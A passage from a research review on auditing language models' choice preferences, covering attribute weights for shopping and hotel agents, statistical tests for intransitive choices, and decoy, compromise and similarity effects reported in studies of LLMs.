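With ordinary prompts, the larger models nearly always preferred lower prices and higher ratings. They also favoured endorsed products, whether the endorsement was a shop's badge, a Wirecutter recommendation or one of the best-seller claims that Buecheler and colleagues put a price on. The size of the effect varied widely. In ACES alone, the same badge was worth from 64% to 253% of the price under the default prompts, depending on the model and on whether it saw a screenshot or a text list.

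Position effects were also common, but their direction could change between settings. In the ACES text list, being first instead of last multiplied Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing a product by 7.5. In ABxLab, viewing a product first lowered the same model's probability of choosing it by 38 percentage points when ratings were equal. An agent that opens two pages in turn has seen the second one more recently, which might explain the reversal, but neither experiment tested this.

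Adding a sentence about the user to the prompt often changed the weights more than switching models did. Under the default prompt in September 2025, the three ACES models had price weights between −1.6 and −2.0. When the prompt mentioned that the user was price-sensitive, the weights were between −5.6 and −9.2. The default weights are therefore most informative about users who say little about what they want, and could be badly wrong for anyone who mentions a budget.

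Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the hotel study, was the most stable under rewording and reacted most strongly to the business traveller. One newer model is weak evidence that later versions will be stable in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed within two months under the same name, so an audit should record the date of its queries as well as the model's name, and repeat some of its tasks later. At the precision ACES achieved, testing about 1,100 pages at each date would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting that change in the top-row weight.

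## Testing for intransitive choices

Putting a dollar value on a harbour view assumes that one set of attribute weights underlies all of a language model's choices. Those weights would give each room a fixed utility, which would rank the rooms from best to worst. A model that usually picks Room A over Room B and Room B over Room C should therefore usually pick A over C. If it usually picks C over A instead, its choices form a cycle that no single set of weights can reproduce.

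A cycle also lets whoever sets the order of comparisons steer the recommendation. Suppose an assistant compares rooms two at a time and keeps the winner. With this cycle, it books Room C if it starts with A and B, Room A if it starts with B and C, and Room B if it starts with A and C.

### How ignoring small differences creates a cycle

The best-known example comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that people's choices can form predictable cycles under the right conditions. These are some of the gambles he used:

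| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Neighbouring gambles differ by only about 4 percentage points in their chance of winning. Someone who ignores such a small difference chooses by prize, taking A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Between A and E, the difference is 17 points, which is too large to ignore, so that person chooses E. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Unlike a plain lexicographic rule, it treats small differences as ties.

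The hotel chooser from the background section, who goes by the view only when prices are within $20 of each other, follows the same kind of rule. Suppose this chooser compares three rooms two at a time: a $200 room with a city view, a $215 room with a garden view and a $230 room with a harbour view. The chooser picks the garden room over the city room, the harbour room over the garden room, and the city room over the harbour room. A logit model with a separate utility for each room fits these choices best by making all three utilities equal, since each room wins once and loses once. It therefore predicts a 50% share in every pair, although the chooser always picks the same room from a given pair.

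*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) tested 20 open language models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, on Tversky's gambles and similar ones. Of 6,000 triples of gambles, 330 produced a cycle. In 222 of these, the model chose the larger prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they were further apart, as Tversky's rule predicts. The other 108 cycles ran in the opposite direction.

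Cycles that arise only because a model is nearly indifferent should go in each direction about equally often, so the imbalance suggests that some models ignore small differences. But the triples share gambles, and one model, Qwen 3 30B, produced 54 of the 222. Song and colleagues also counted any probability above 50% as a preference, so some of the cycles may come from probabilities barely above 50%.

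### What different kinds of noise allow

Because choices are noisy, tests for cycles use probabilities. P(AB) is the probability that the model picks A over B, and the three standard conditions are:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least 50%, P(AC) is at least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | If P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least 50%, P(AC) is at least as large as the larger of them |
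| Triangle condition | P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CA) ≤ 2 |

Each condition has to hold however one assigns the letters to the options.

If the noise is independent and identically distributed, as in the logit model, the choice probability depends only on the gap in fixed utility and rises with it. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either, and strong stochastic transitivity must hold. A violation therefore rules out the logit model and every other model with such noise.

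It doesn't rule out a single ranking. Suppose each room's noise is independent and normal but has its own variance. Then

P(AB) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where μ is a room's average utility, σ² is its variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let the averages of Rooms A, B and C be 1, 0.5 and 0, and let the standard deviations be 0.5, 0.5 and 3, perhaps because Room C's description is vague. A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 57% of the time, but A beats C only 63% of the time. This breaks the strong condition even though the averages rank the rooms perfectly well.

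Weak stochastic transitivity always holds in this model, because the room with the higher average wins more than half the time. Alongside the weak and strong versions, *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how worms choose between smells, lists a moderate version, which requires P(AC) to be at least as large as the smaller of P(AB) and P(BC). This version also always holds, because the noise in comparing A with C, √(σ_A² + σ_C²), can't exceed the sum of the corresponding terms for the other two pairs.

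The normal distribution matters here because independent noise can produce a cycle when its shape differs between options. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) gives a counterexample with three dice. One has the sides 2, 4 and 9, another has 1, 6 and 8, and the last has 3, 5 and 7, with each number appearing twice. All three average 5, but each die beats the next one around the loop with probability 5/9. Such cycles are limited, since with three options the three probabilities around the loop can't all exceed about 61.8%.

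### Two cycles with different explanations

Stronger cycles can arise when a model does not use the same weights every time. Consider these three rooms:

| Room | Price | View | Walk to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | city | 10 minutes |
| B | $220 | harbour | 15 minutes |
| C | $240 | garden | 5 minutes |

Suppose a language model reasons before it answers, and puts nearly all the weight on price in a third of its answers, on the view in another third and on the walk in the rest. Its rankings of the rooms are then A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, respectively. Overall, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. These choices form a cycle even though each answer follows a sensible set of weights.

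If a model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, the triangle condition says that its probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to at most 2. This is because any one ranking satisfies at most two of these three preferences, so the average number satisfied can't exceed two, however often the model uses each ranking. When each probability is 2/3, the sum is exactly 2, and an equal mixture of three rankings fits the cycle. When each is 80%, the sum is 2.4, which is too high for any mixture of rankings.

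A different rule could produce the stronger cycle with the same three rooms. Suppose the model picks the room that is better on more attributes. Room A beats B on price and the walk, B beats C on price and the view, and C beats A on the view and the walk. A model that follows this rule in 60% of tasks and picks at random in the rest will choose the winner of each pair 80% of the time. Makhijani and Ugander prove that majority votes over three attributes can produce cycles in which each choice is as close to certain as one likes. This matters for shopping agents because the ABxLab experiments suggested that they respond mainly to which product is cheaper or better rated, not to the size of the difference.

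The following examples show that the conditions test different things.

| P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Strong | Weak | Triangle | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | holds | holds | holds | logit model |
| 76% | 57% | 63% | fails | holds | holds | unequal variances |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | fails | holds | mixture of rankings |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | fails | holds | fails | no mixture of rankings |
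| 80% | 80% | 20% | fails | fails | fails | counting attributes |

### The evidence for growing coherence

*Utility Engineering* makes the best-known case for treating a language model's choices as the product of one ranking. The researchers asked 23 language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, to choose between outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They usually asked each question ten times in each order at temperature 1. They fitted the choices with a Thurstonian model, the normal model above with a separate mean and variance for every outcome.

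More capable models had more decisive preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately. The probability that a randomly drawn triple formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three pairs are cycles.

This is good evidence that the larger models have a fairly stable overall ranking of very different outcomes, but weaker evidence about close decisions. A list that includes both a free kayak and a catastrophic asteroid impact produces many triples with an obvious order, and a model that ignores small differences would rarely choose intransitively among them. The models were also forced to choose, which can make indifference look like preference.

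A ranking is also a weaker result than a set of attribute weights. The Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own utility but doesn't break that utility down by attribute. A language model could rank hotel rooms without cycles and still value a harbour view at $60 in a cheap room and $10 in an expensive one.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) later also found fewer cycles in more capable models, in a set of 20. This only partly supports the trend, because the paper calculated cycle rates from the observed choices, which include position bias. A model that always picks the first option, and sees each pair once in a random order, will produce cycles in 25% of triples without comparing the options.

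After the researchers excluded models with strong position bias, the correlation between capability and the cycle rate was −0.60 in one set of comparisons. In the other it was −0.25 and no longer significant. They prefer the unfiltered results because they consider the choices incoherent whatever the cause. The cause matters for estimating attribute weights, though, because a position term in the logit model can account for a bias towards the first room but not for cyclic preferences among the rooms themselves.

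### One ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that language models switch between several rankings. They gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt, and labelled the options with random letters.

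Their test first sorts the items by how often they win on average. For every triple A, B, C in that order, it then calculates how far P(AC) falls short of strong stochastic transitivity:

shortfall = max(0, max(P(AB), P(BC)) − P(AC))

If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. The test statistic is the average shortfall over all triples.

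Sampling error alone makes some shortfalls positive, so the researchers needed a benchmark. Adapting earlier work by Singh and Davidov, they assumed that each choice probability depends only on the difference between the two items' average win rates. They estimated the curve relating this difference to the choice probability, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it, and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task.

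The researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order, to check that pooling different prompts had not created the violations. The shortfall still exceeded the benchmark every time. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. The benchmark depends on an approximation that works best when the items have similar scores, so the smallest excesses mean little even if they are statistically significant.

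To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture Bradley–Terry model. The Bradley–Terry model is the logit model for pairs, with one score per item. The mixture has several lists of scores, called components, and each answer draws on one of them:

P(AB) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(θₖ,A − θₖ,B)))]

Here πₖ is the share of answers that use component k, θₖ,A is the score of item A in that component, and αₖ is the probability that an answer from that component is a coin flip. This table shows the effective number of components, which is 1 when one component accounts for all the answers and 2 when two account for half each. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.

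| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

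The fit allowed at most five components, and in simulations it recovered them less reliably when the true number was five. The highest numbers in the table are therefore best read as "many components" rather than as exact counts.

When the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted the missing answers at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases. The gains were largest for the half-lives and the car dilemmas.

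The components may reflect confusion rather than different values. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations, Denver, whose true rank is 19th, ranked third in two components that together made up 41% of the answers, and 41st in the largest component. That looks like confusion about Denver. In a hotel experiment, a second component might likewise reflect a misreading of "non-refundable" rather than a separate preference about rooms.

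### Which findings rule out unequal variances

Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, which requires independent and identically distributed noise. In economics and psychology, "random utility model" usually covers a much wider class. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* belongs to this wider class and can violate strong stochastic transitivity, because each outcome has its own variance. A mixture of rankings, the explanation that Chawla and colleagues favour, also belongs to this class.

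The excess shortfalls in their main result therefore count against the logit model and others with identical noise, but not against a single ranking with unequal variances. The prediction results don't rule out such a ranking either, because the mixture was compared only with one-component Bradley–Terry models. With 50 items, a five-component mixture has 250 scores and a single Bradley–Terry model has 50. A model with a mean and a variance for each item would have 100 parameters and would have been an informative comparison.

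A majority cycle is better evidence against unequal variances as the explanation. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom to sacrifice, it picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Independent normal noise cannot produce this cycle, whatever the means and variances. But this is one example from 19,600 triples, and it comes from answers pooled over prompts and orders. The published results for the controls include shortfalls from the strong condition but not the number of majority cycles within a single prompt and order, which would decide the question.

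The mixture doesn't explain all the violations either. In eight combinations of model and task, the fit produced just one component, which would have to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but the median excess in those cases was still between 1.1 and 7.7 percentage points. Unequal variances might explain this, as might noise that is smaller when two options are easy to compare. For example, the shopping agents that reliably spotted a small discount on otherwise identical listings could choose the cheaper copy nearly every time and still be undecided between either copy and a different product.

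### Averages can hide cycles or create them

Pooling answers from different rankings can create a cycle, as the three hotel rooms showed, but it can also hide one. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations involved seven principles, such as loyalty and physical care. Each model compared them at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all. The researchers read the probabilities directly from the first token, so there was no sampling error.

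Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets, and a mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of them. But when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests, and their rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's 12 sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the triples that broke it, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

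Mixtures scored low partly because the models were so decisive. If P(AB) and P(BC) are both 99%, the triangle condition requires P(AC) to be at least 98%, while weak stochastic transitivity requires only 50%. A model that picks each option in every pair 50% of the time passes the triangle test easily. In the gambling experiment, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 increased the average number of sets that a mixture could fit from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. Song and colleagues attribute this increase to flatter probabilities rather than better preferences.

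### Choosing the triples for an audit

A random sample of triples shows how common cycles are in ordinary use, but most random triples have an obvious order, so an audit should also include triples that are likely to cycle. In one kind, which follows Tversky, one attribute improves in small steps from one option to the next while another gets worse. In another kind, each option is best on a different attribute, as with the three rooms above. The options in each triple should be close in overall appeal, which a researcher can arrange with weights from a pilot study.

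Groups of four or five options are more efficient than separate triples because each pair belongs to more than one triple. Five rooms, for example, make 10 pairs, which cover 10 triples. With up to five options, the triangle conditions are also enough to determine whether some mixture of rankings fits, but with six or more, further conditions are needed.

Every pair should appear in both orders, in a fresh conversation each time. When Song and colleagues showed 12 models a record of their last ten choices, the average number of sets that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30. Order also matters because a model that always picks the first room will appear to have a perfectly transitive ranking if Room A always comes before B and C, and B always comes before C. Testing transitivity in each order separately, and then in the average of the two, reveals this bias.

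### Separating cycles from sampling error

Suppose a language model's choices follow a logit model in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. With 15 answers per pair, the observed majorities will form a cycle about 19% of the time, even though the true probabilities are transitive. If the language model is indifferent among all three options, a cycle will appear 25% of the time, and collecting more answers won't reduce that rate.

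Researchers have argued about this problem for decades. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed his data and later studies and insisted that any claim of a violation needs "evidence beyond a reasonable doubt". Summarizing that work, Regenwetter concluded that people's choices were consistent with preferences that vary but are always transitive.

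They take transitivity as the null hypothesis and test whether the data reject it. Finding a majority cycle then requires each of the three shares to be significantly above 50%. With 15 answers per pair, the model would have to choose the winner at least 12 times in every pair. If the true probabilities are 2/3, about 80 answers per pair give an 80% chance of detecting the cycle, but if they are only 55%, the same chance requires nearly 1,000.

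For the triangle condition, the researcher tests whether the sum is significantly above 2. With 15 answers per pair, the standard error at a sum of 2 is about 0.21, so the sum has to exceed roughly 2.35 to be significant. Shares of 11 out of 15 around the loop add up to only 2.2, which could easily come from a mixture of rankings. If the true shares are 80%, about 25 answers per pair are enough to detect the cycle most of the time.

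These calculations treat one triple at a time. With several options, all the conditions have to hold at once, and the usual significance tests don't apply directly. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* provides a worked example with human subjects. The study collected 15 choices for each of the 10 pairs among five items, checked the triangle conditions, and then ran a program called QTEST on the sets that failed.

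As with interactions, a search through thousands of triples will find some cycles by chance, so the researcher needs to confirm any cycles with new answers. To conclude that the attributes cause a cycle, the researcher also has to reproduce it with other wordings and with other rooms that have the same attribute differences.

### How large is the cyclic part?

A statistically significant violation of transitivity may still be too small to matter. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits comparisons into a part that follows a ranking and a part that is cyclical. Singh and Davidov developed the method for numerical outcomes such as score margins, but the same algebra works for log-odds.

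Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. The log-odds are 0.85 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and −0.41 for C over A. Under a logit model these must sum to zero, but they sum to 1.29. Dividing that evenly among the three comparisons gives a cyclic part of 0.43 each. If the price weight is −0.02 per dollar, this has the same effect as a price difference of about $21.

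The ranking part is also worth about $21 for each step from A to B and from B to C, so the cyclic part is substantial here. The choices still contain no majority cycle, because A beats C, so an audit that only counts cycles would miss the cyclic part.

### When to report a mixture of weights

A mixture of weights is the attribute version of the mixture Bradley–Terry model. The logit formula stays the same, but each component has its own weights on price, view and so on:

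Pᵢ = Σₖ πₖ exp(βₖ·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βₖ·xⱼ)

This model is demanding to estimate. For the seven hotel attributes in Reusens and colleagues' experiment, three sets of weights require 33 numbers instead of the 11 in a single set, plus two to describe how often the language model uses each set. The transitivity tests can show whether the model is worth trying to estimate.

| Result | What to report |
|---|---|
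| No violations beyond sampling error | One set of weights |
| Strong condition fails, weak condition holds | One set of weights with unequal noise, if it predicts new pairs well |
| Cycles appear only after pooling prompts or orders | Separate weights for each prompt, with a term for position |
| Cycles within one prompt, triangle condition holds | A mixture of weights, if it predicts new pairs better than the alternatives |
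| Triangle condition fails within one prompt | No single set or mixture for those comparisons; look for another rule, such as ignoring small differences |

Choices that pass the triangle test could come from a mixture, but other models could also produce them. The researcher should therefore compare the mixture with alternatives that include the ordinary logit model and a model with unequal variances, using held-out pairs that include whole triples. The mixture's components should also reappear when the researcher repeats the analysis with new tasks. If the language model writes out its reasoning, answers that the mixture assigns to a "price" component should discuss price more than the others do.

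At temperature zero, a mixture can't explain a cycle within one fixed prompt if the model gives the same answer every time, because all three probabilities are then 1 and sum to 3. The model may still use different weights for different pairs, but then the researcher has to explain what about a pair triggers each set of weights.

When a mixture does fit, averaging its components can be misleading. For the three rooms with different strengths, every answer would reflect a strong preference based on price, the view or the walk, but a single set of weights would imply that the model was indifferent among the rooms. A traveller gets only one of those answers, so it is more useful to know the three sets of weights and how often the model uses each.

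## Testing for decoy, compromise and similarity effects

Transitivity tests compare options two at a time, but a booking site shows a whole list. If one set of weights gives every room a fixed utility, adding a room that hardly anyone would book should not change the choice between two better rooms.

### What the logit model predicts for a longer list

For any two options i and j in the same choice set, the sum at the bottom of the logit formula is the same, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

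Pᵢ / Pⱼ = exp(β·xᵢ) / exp(β·xⱼ) = exp(β·xᵢ − β·xⱼ)

The ratio of two options' choice probabilities doesn't depend on the other options, so adding one leaves the ratio unchanged. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the background example, the model picks Room A 60% of the time and Room B 40%. If a third room takes 20% of the choices, A and B have to split the remaining 80% in the same ratio, 48% to 32%.

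Regularity is a weaker property. It requires only that adding an option never raises another option's probability of being chosen, so Room A could have any share up to 60%.

IIA can fail even for a sensible chooser. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music, and later writers retold his example with buses. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under IIA, the car and the red bus must keep equal shares, so the logit model predicts a third for each option. More realistically, the car would keep its 50% and each bus would get 25%. The ratio of car to red bus then doubles, which breaks IIA, but no existing option has gained share, so regularity holds. A booking site creates the same situation when it lists one room under two rate plans.

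### Three ways to add a room

Suppose two rooms cost the same and have scores out of 10 for location and comfort. Each of the other rooms in the table could be added to the list as a third option.

| Room | Location | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 7 |
| Twin of B | 4 | 7 |
| Decoy | 6 | 3 |
| Extreme | 10 | 1 |

Adding the twin may produce a similarity effect, which Tversky described in 1972. The twin takes its share mainly from B, the room it resembles, so A gains relative to B. As in the bus example, this violates only IIA.

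The decoy is worse than A on both scores, but it has a better location than B. Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that adding such an option can make people more likely to choose the option that beats it, which here is Room A. This decoy effect violates IIA if A's share rises relative to B's. It also violates regularity if A's share rises above its share when only A and B were offered.

Adding the extreme room makes A the middle option. Simonson described the resulting compromise effect in 1989. This effect also violates IIA when A gains share relative to B, and it violates regularity when A's own share rises.

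The decoy resembles A, so a similarity effect would make it take share from A. A decoy effect would increase A's share, so the two effects can cancel out.

### What other random utility models allow

The nested logit model puts similar options into groups called nests. If a nest contains n identical buses, the odds of choosing a bus over the car are proportional to n^λ instead of n. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary logit model, and as λ approaches zero the buses count as a single option. With two buses and λ = 0.5, the probability of choosing the car is 41% if the car and each bus are equally attractive.

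This model also implies that the better of two near-copies should win more often than an ordinary logit model predicts, because the log-odds between two options in the same nest are their difference in utility divided by λ. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this pattern in 1.8 million human votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of the decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

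Mixed logit, in which the weights vary from answer to answer, can produce similarity effects too. Suppose that in half of a model's answers, location has a weight of 1 per point and comfort has a weight of 0, and in the other half the weights are reversed. A and B then each get 50% of the choices. When the twin of B is added to the list, it mostly splits the answers based on comfort with B, so A keeps 47%. A single set of weights fitted to the pairs would predict 33% for A.

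Neither model can violate regularity, nor can any other random utility model. Whatever utilities the three rooms draw, A can be the best of the three only if it is also the better of the original two, so its probability of winning can't go up when the third room is added. As *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) notes, this rules out a decoy that raises the target's own share.

### How a decoy distorts the weights

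With the made-up weights of −0.02 per dollar and +1.2 for a harbour view, a $200 city room and a $260 harbour room are each chosen half the time when offered as a pair. Suppose every task also includes a $280 harbour room, a decoy that adds 0.4 to the $260 room's utility.

| Room | Share predicted from pairs | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| $200, city view | 37% | 32% |
| $260, harbour view | 37% | 47% |
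| $280, harbour view | 25% | 21% |

A researcher who estimated the weights from pairs would underestimate the $260 room by 10 percentage points.

A researcher who had only the three-room tasks would have a less visible problem, because weights of −0.04 per dollar and +2.8 for the view reproduce all three actual shares exactly. But these weights imply that the view is worth $70 instead of $60. They also predict that a harbour room costing $50 extra would be chosen in 69% of pairs, when the true figure is 55%. The shares don't violate regularity either, because the $260 room's share is still below 50%.

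Using a $220 city room as the decoy in half of the tasks, to put it on the other side, would bring the estimated value of the view back to $60, but both weights would still be about 55% too large. Random designs with three or more options create decoys by chance, usually on both sides, so they are already partly balanced.

### Early tests on language models

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) asked models to choose between phones, frying pans, cars and properties described by price and quality. It then added a decoy and recorded the change in the target's share. The last column here is the average of the paper's two results.

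| Model | Target is the pricier option | Target is the cheaper option | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | −15 points | −17 | −16 |
| text-davinci-002 | −13 | −8 | −10.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | −2 | +8 | +3 |
| T5 | +2 | −15 | −6.5 |
| Flan-T5 | −18 | +20 | +1 |
| Mistral 7B | +3 | −5 | −1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +24 | −3 | +10.5 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that training models to follow instructions tends to strengthen the bias, and average scores do rise with that training in all three model families. But much of the rise could come from models learning to reject bad options. A model that picked at random would score −17, because its target's share would fall from a half to a third, while one that ignored the decoy would score zero. Flan-T5 moved towards the cheaper product wherever the decoy was, so its score of +20 isn't good evidence of a strong decoy effect. Detecting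 this requires testing the decoy on both sides.

The evidence from hiring is stronger. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between candidates for six occupations. In the nursing example, the target candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the competitor had the reverse. The decoy had two years and five, so it was worse than the target on both attributes but better than the competitor on patient care. Averaged over all orders of the candidates, adding the decoy raised the target's own share in every occupation with GPT-3.5 and in five of the six with GPT-4. No random utility model with fixed utilities can produce such an increase.

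The exception for GPT-4 was mechanical engineers, where the target gained only when the decoy had the same degree. Valkanova and Yordanov tried decoys throughout the attribute space. Decoys that were worse than both other candidates had little influence, while decoys with extreme qualifications helped the more balanced candidate, as in a compromise effect. This effect of extreme decoys was clear in GPT-4 and weaker in GPT-3.5. With GPT-3.5, a decoy also helped the target more when both had the same gender.

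Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. An applicant could exploit it by sending in a second, slightly worse CV under another name. An outdated CV left in the database might also trigger it by accident.

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models and reports similarity, attraction and compromise effects in all of them. It also reports repulsion, in which adding a decoy makes a model less likely to choose the option that beats the decoy. Prompts that asked for suggestions or for pros and cons, instead of a decision, gave further evidence that the added option had an effect. The paper's summary gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how often these effects would change a recommendation.

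### What an added label does to Jev

The most careful test of IIA so far concerns Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option (see the section on rewording). In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls. They had Jev choose the right label for texts such as messages from bank customers. For each text, they offered the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label.

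Noise makes the odds vary between identical calls, so every option set was run twice and this variation was subtracted. In the two main data sets, adding one label shifted the log-odds between the original two by 0.20 to 0.52 (a root-mean-square average). Even an unrelated label that got at most 0.1% of the probability shifted them by 0.20 or more. A shift of 0.3 changes a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%, depending on the direction.

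Most of these shifts didn't change the answer. In the banking data, an added label changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, or 15% when the label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer.

A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from it, which moved the log-odds by 0.10 towards the right answer. This is a similarity effect, since a decoy effect would have moved the log-odds the other way. A label similar to the right answer made no detectable difference when listed last.

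The paraphrase of the wrong answer is the closest equivalent to the blue bus in the red bus/blue bus problem. When it was added, the right answer's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. Luce's rule, the logit model's version of IIA, predicts a fall to about 0.49 if the paraphrase is as attractive as the original wording. The paraphrase was less attractive, with a probability of 0.124 against 0.236 for the original, but allowing for that raises the prediction only to about 0.56.

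None of this shows that Jev is immune to decoys. The added labels were similar to an existing option but not inferior to it on the same attributes, and sorting messages has a right answer, which choosing a hotel often doesn't. Rajput and colleagues leave tests of decoys, compromises and regularity to future work.

As a remedy, they tested asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. This made the scores almost independent of the list, but Jev then picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. An (2026) reports in *Prism-1* that a model can learn to score options both independently and accurately. When An tested a trained model that saw all the options together, adding one element to a web page steered 25% to 32% of the model's choices.

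Independent scoring satisfies IIA, so it also reintroduces the bus problem. In Kev-4B, a model that scores each label separately, the paraphrase took probability from the right answer almost as Luce's rule predicts. An assistant that always recommends the top-scoring hotel avoids this, because adding a duplicate can't move a lower-scoring hotel above the top one.

### Tests on newer general models

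Buchanan and Foster tested IIA in their portfolio experiment by adding a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others. They scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other did not change. The last two columns convert their average scores into approximate changes in the odds, and then into the change in expected return that would have the same effect.

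| Model | IIA score | Odds change by a factor of | Equivalent change in annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 15 | 1.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.503 | 3.0 | 3.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5 | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 1.2 | 4.1 points |

All twelve models in the study scored below 1, but the scores are a poor way to rank them. Llama's score is the highest mostly because its choices are so noisy that all its log-odds are small. Measured in terms of return, the added portfolio's effect was larger on Llama than on Gemma. The commercial models' scores may also be somewhat too low, because the researchers had to estimate some of these models' probabilities from repeated answers, and sampling error looks like a violation.

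Both original portfolios beat the added one, so this experiment tests IIA but not the decoy effect. Its result doesn't contradict the hiring study, in which such options had little influence, because a large change in odds can barely change how often a model picks an option. If a model picks one portfolio 99.9% of the time, a fivefold change in the odds moves that share by less than half a percentage point.

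Removing an option can have similar effects. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about the importance of family. If the answer "not at all important" is removed, the model's odds of choosing "very important" over "not very important" might fall from 12:1 to 5:1, even though the model hardly ever chose the removed answer.

Bakshi and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for similarity effects. In 138,400 trials, these models judged which of two or three answers to a prompt was best. Some sets of three contained two answers from sibling models, such as two versions of Llama, and one from a model outside that family. In the comparison sets, an unrelated answer of similar strength replaced one of the sibling answers.

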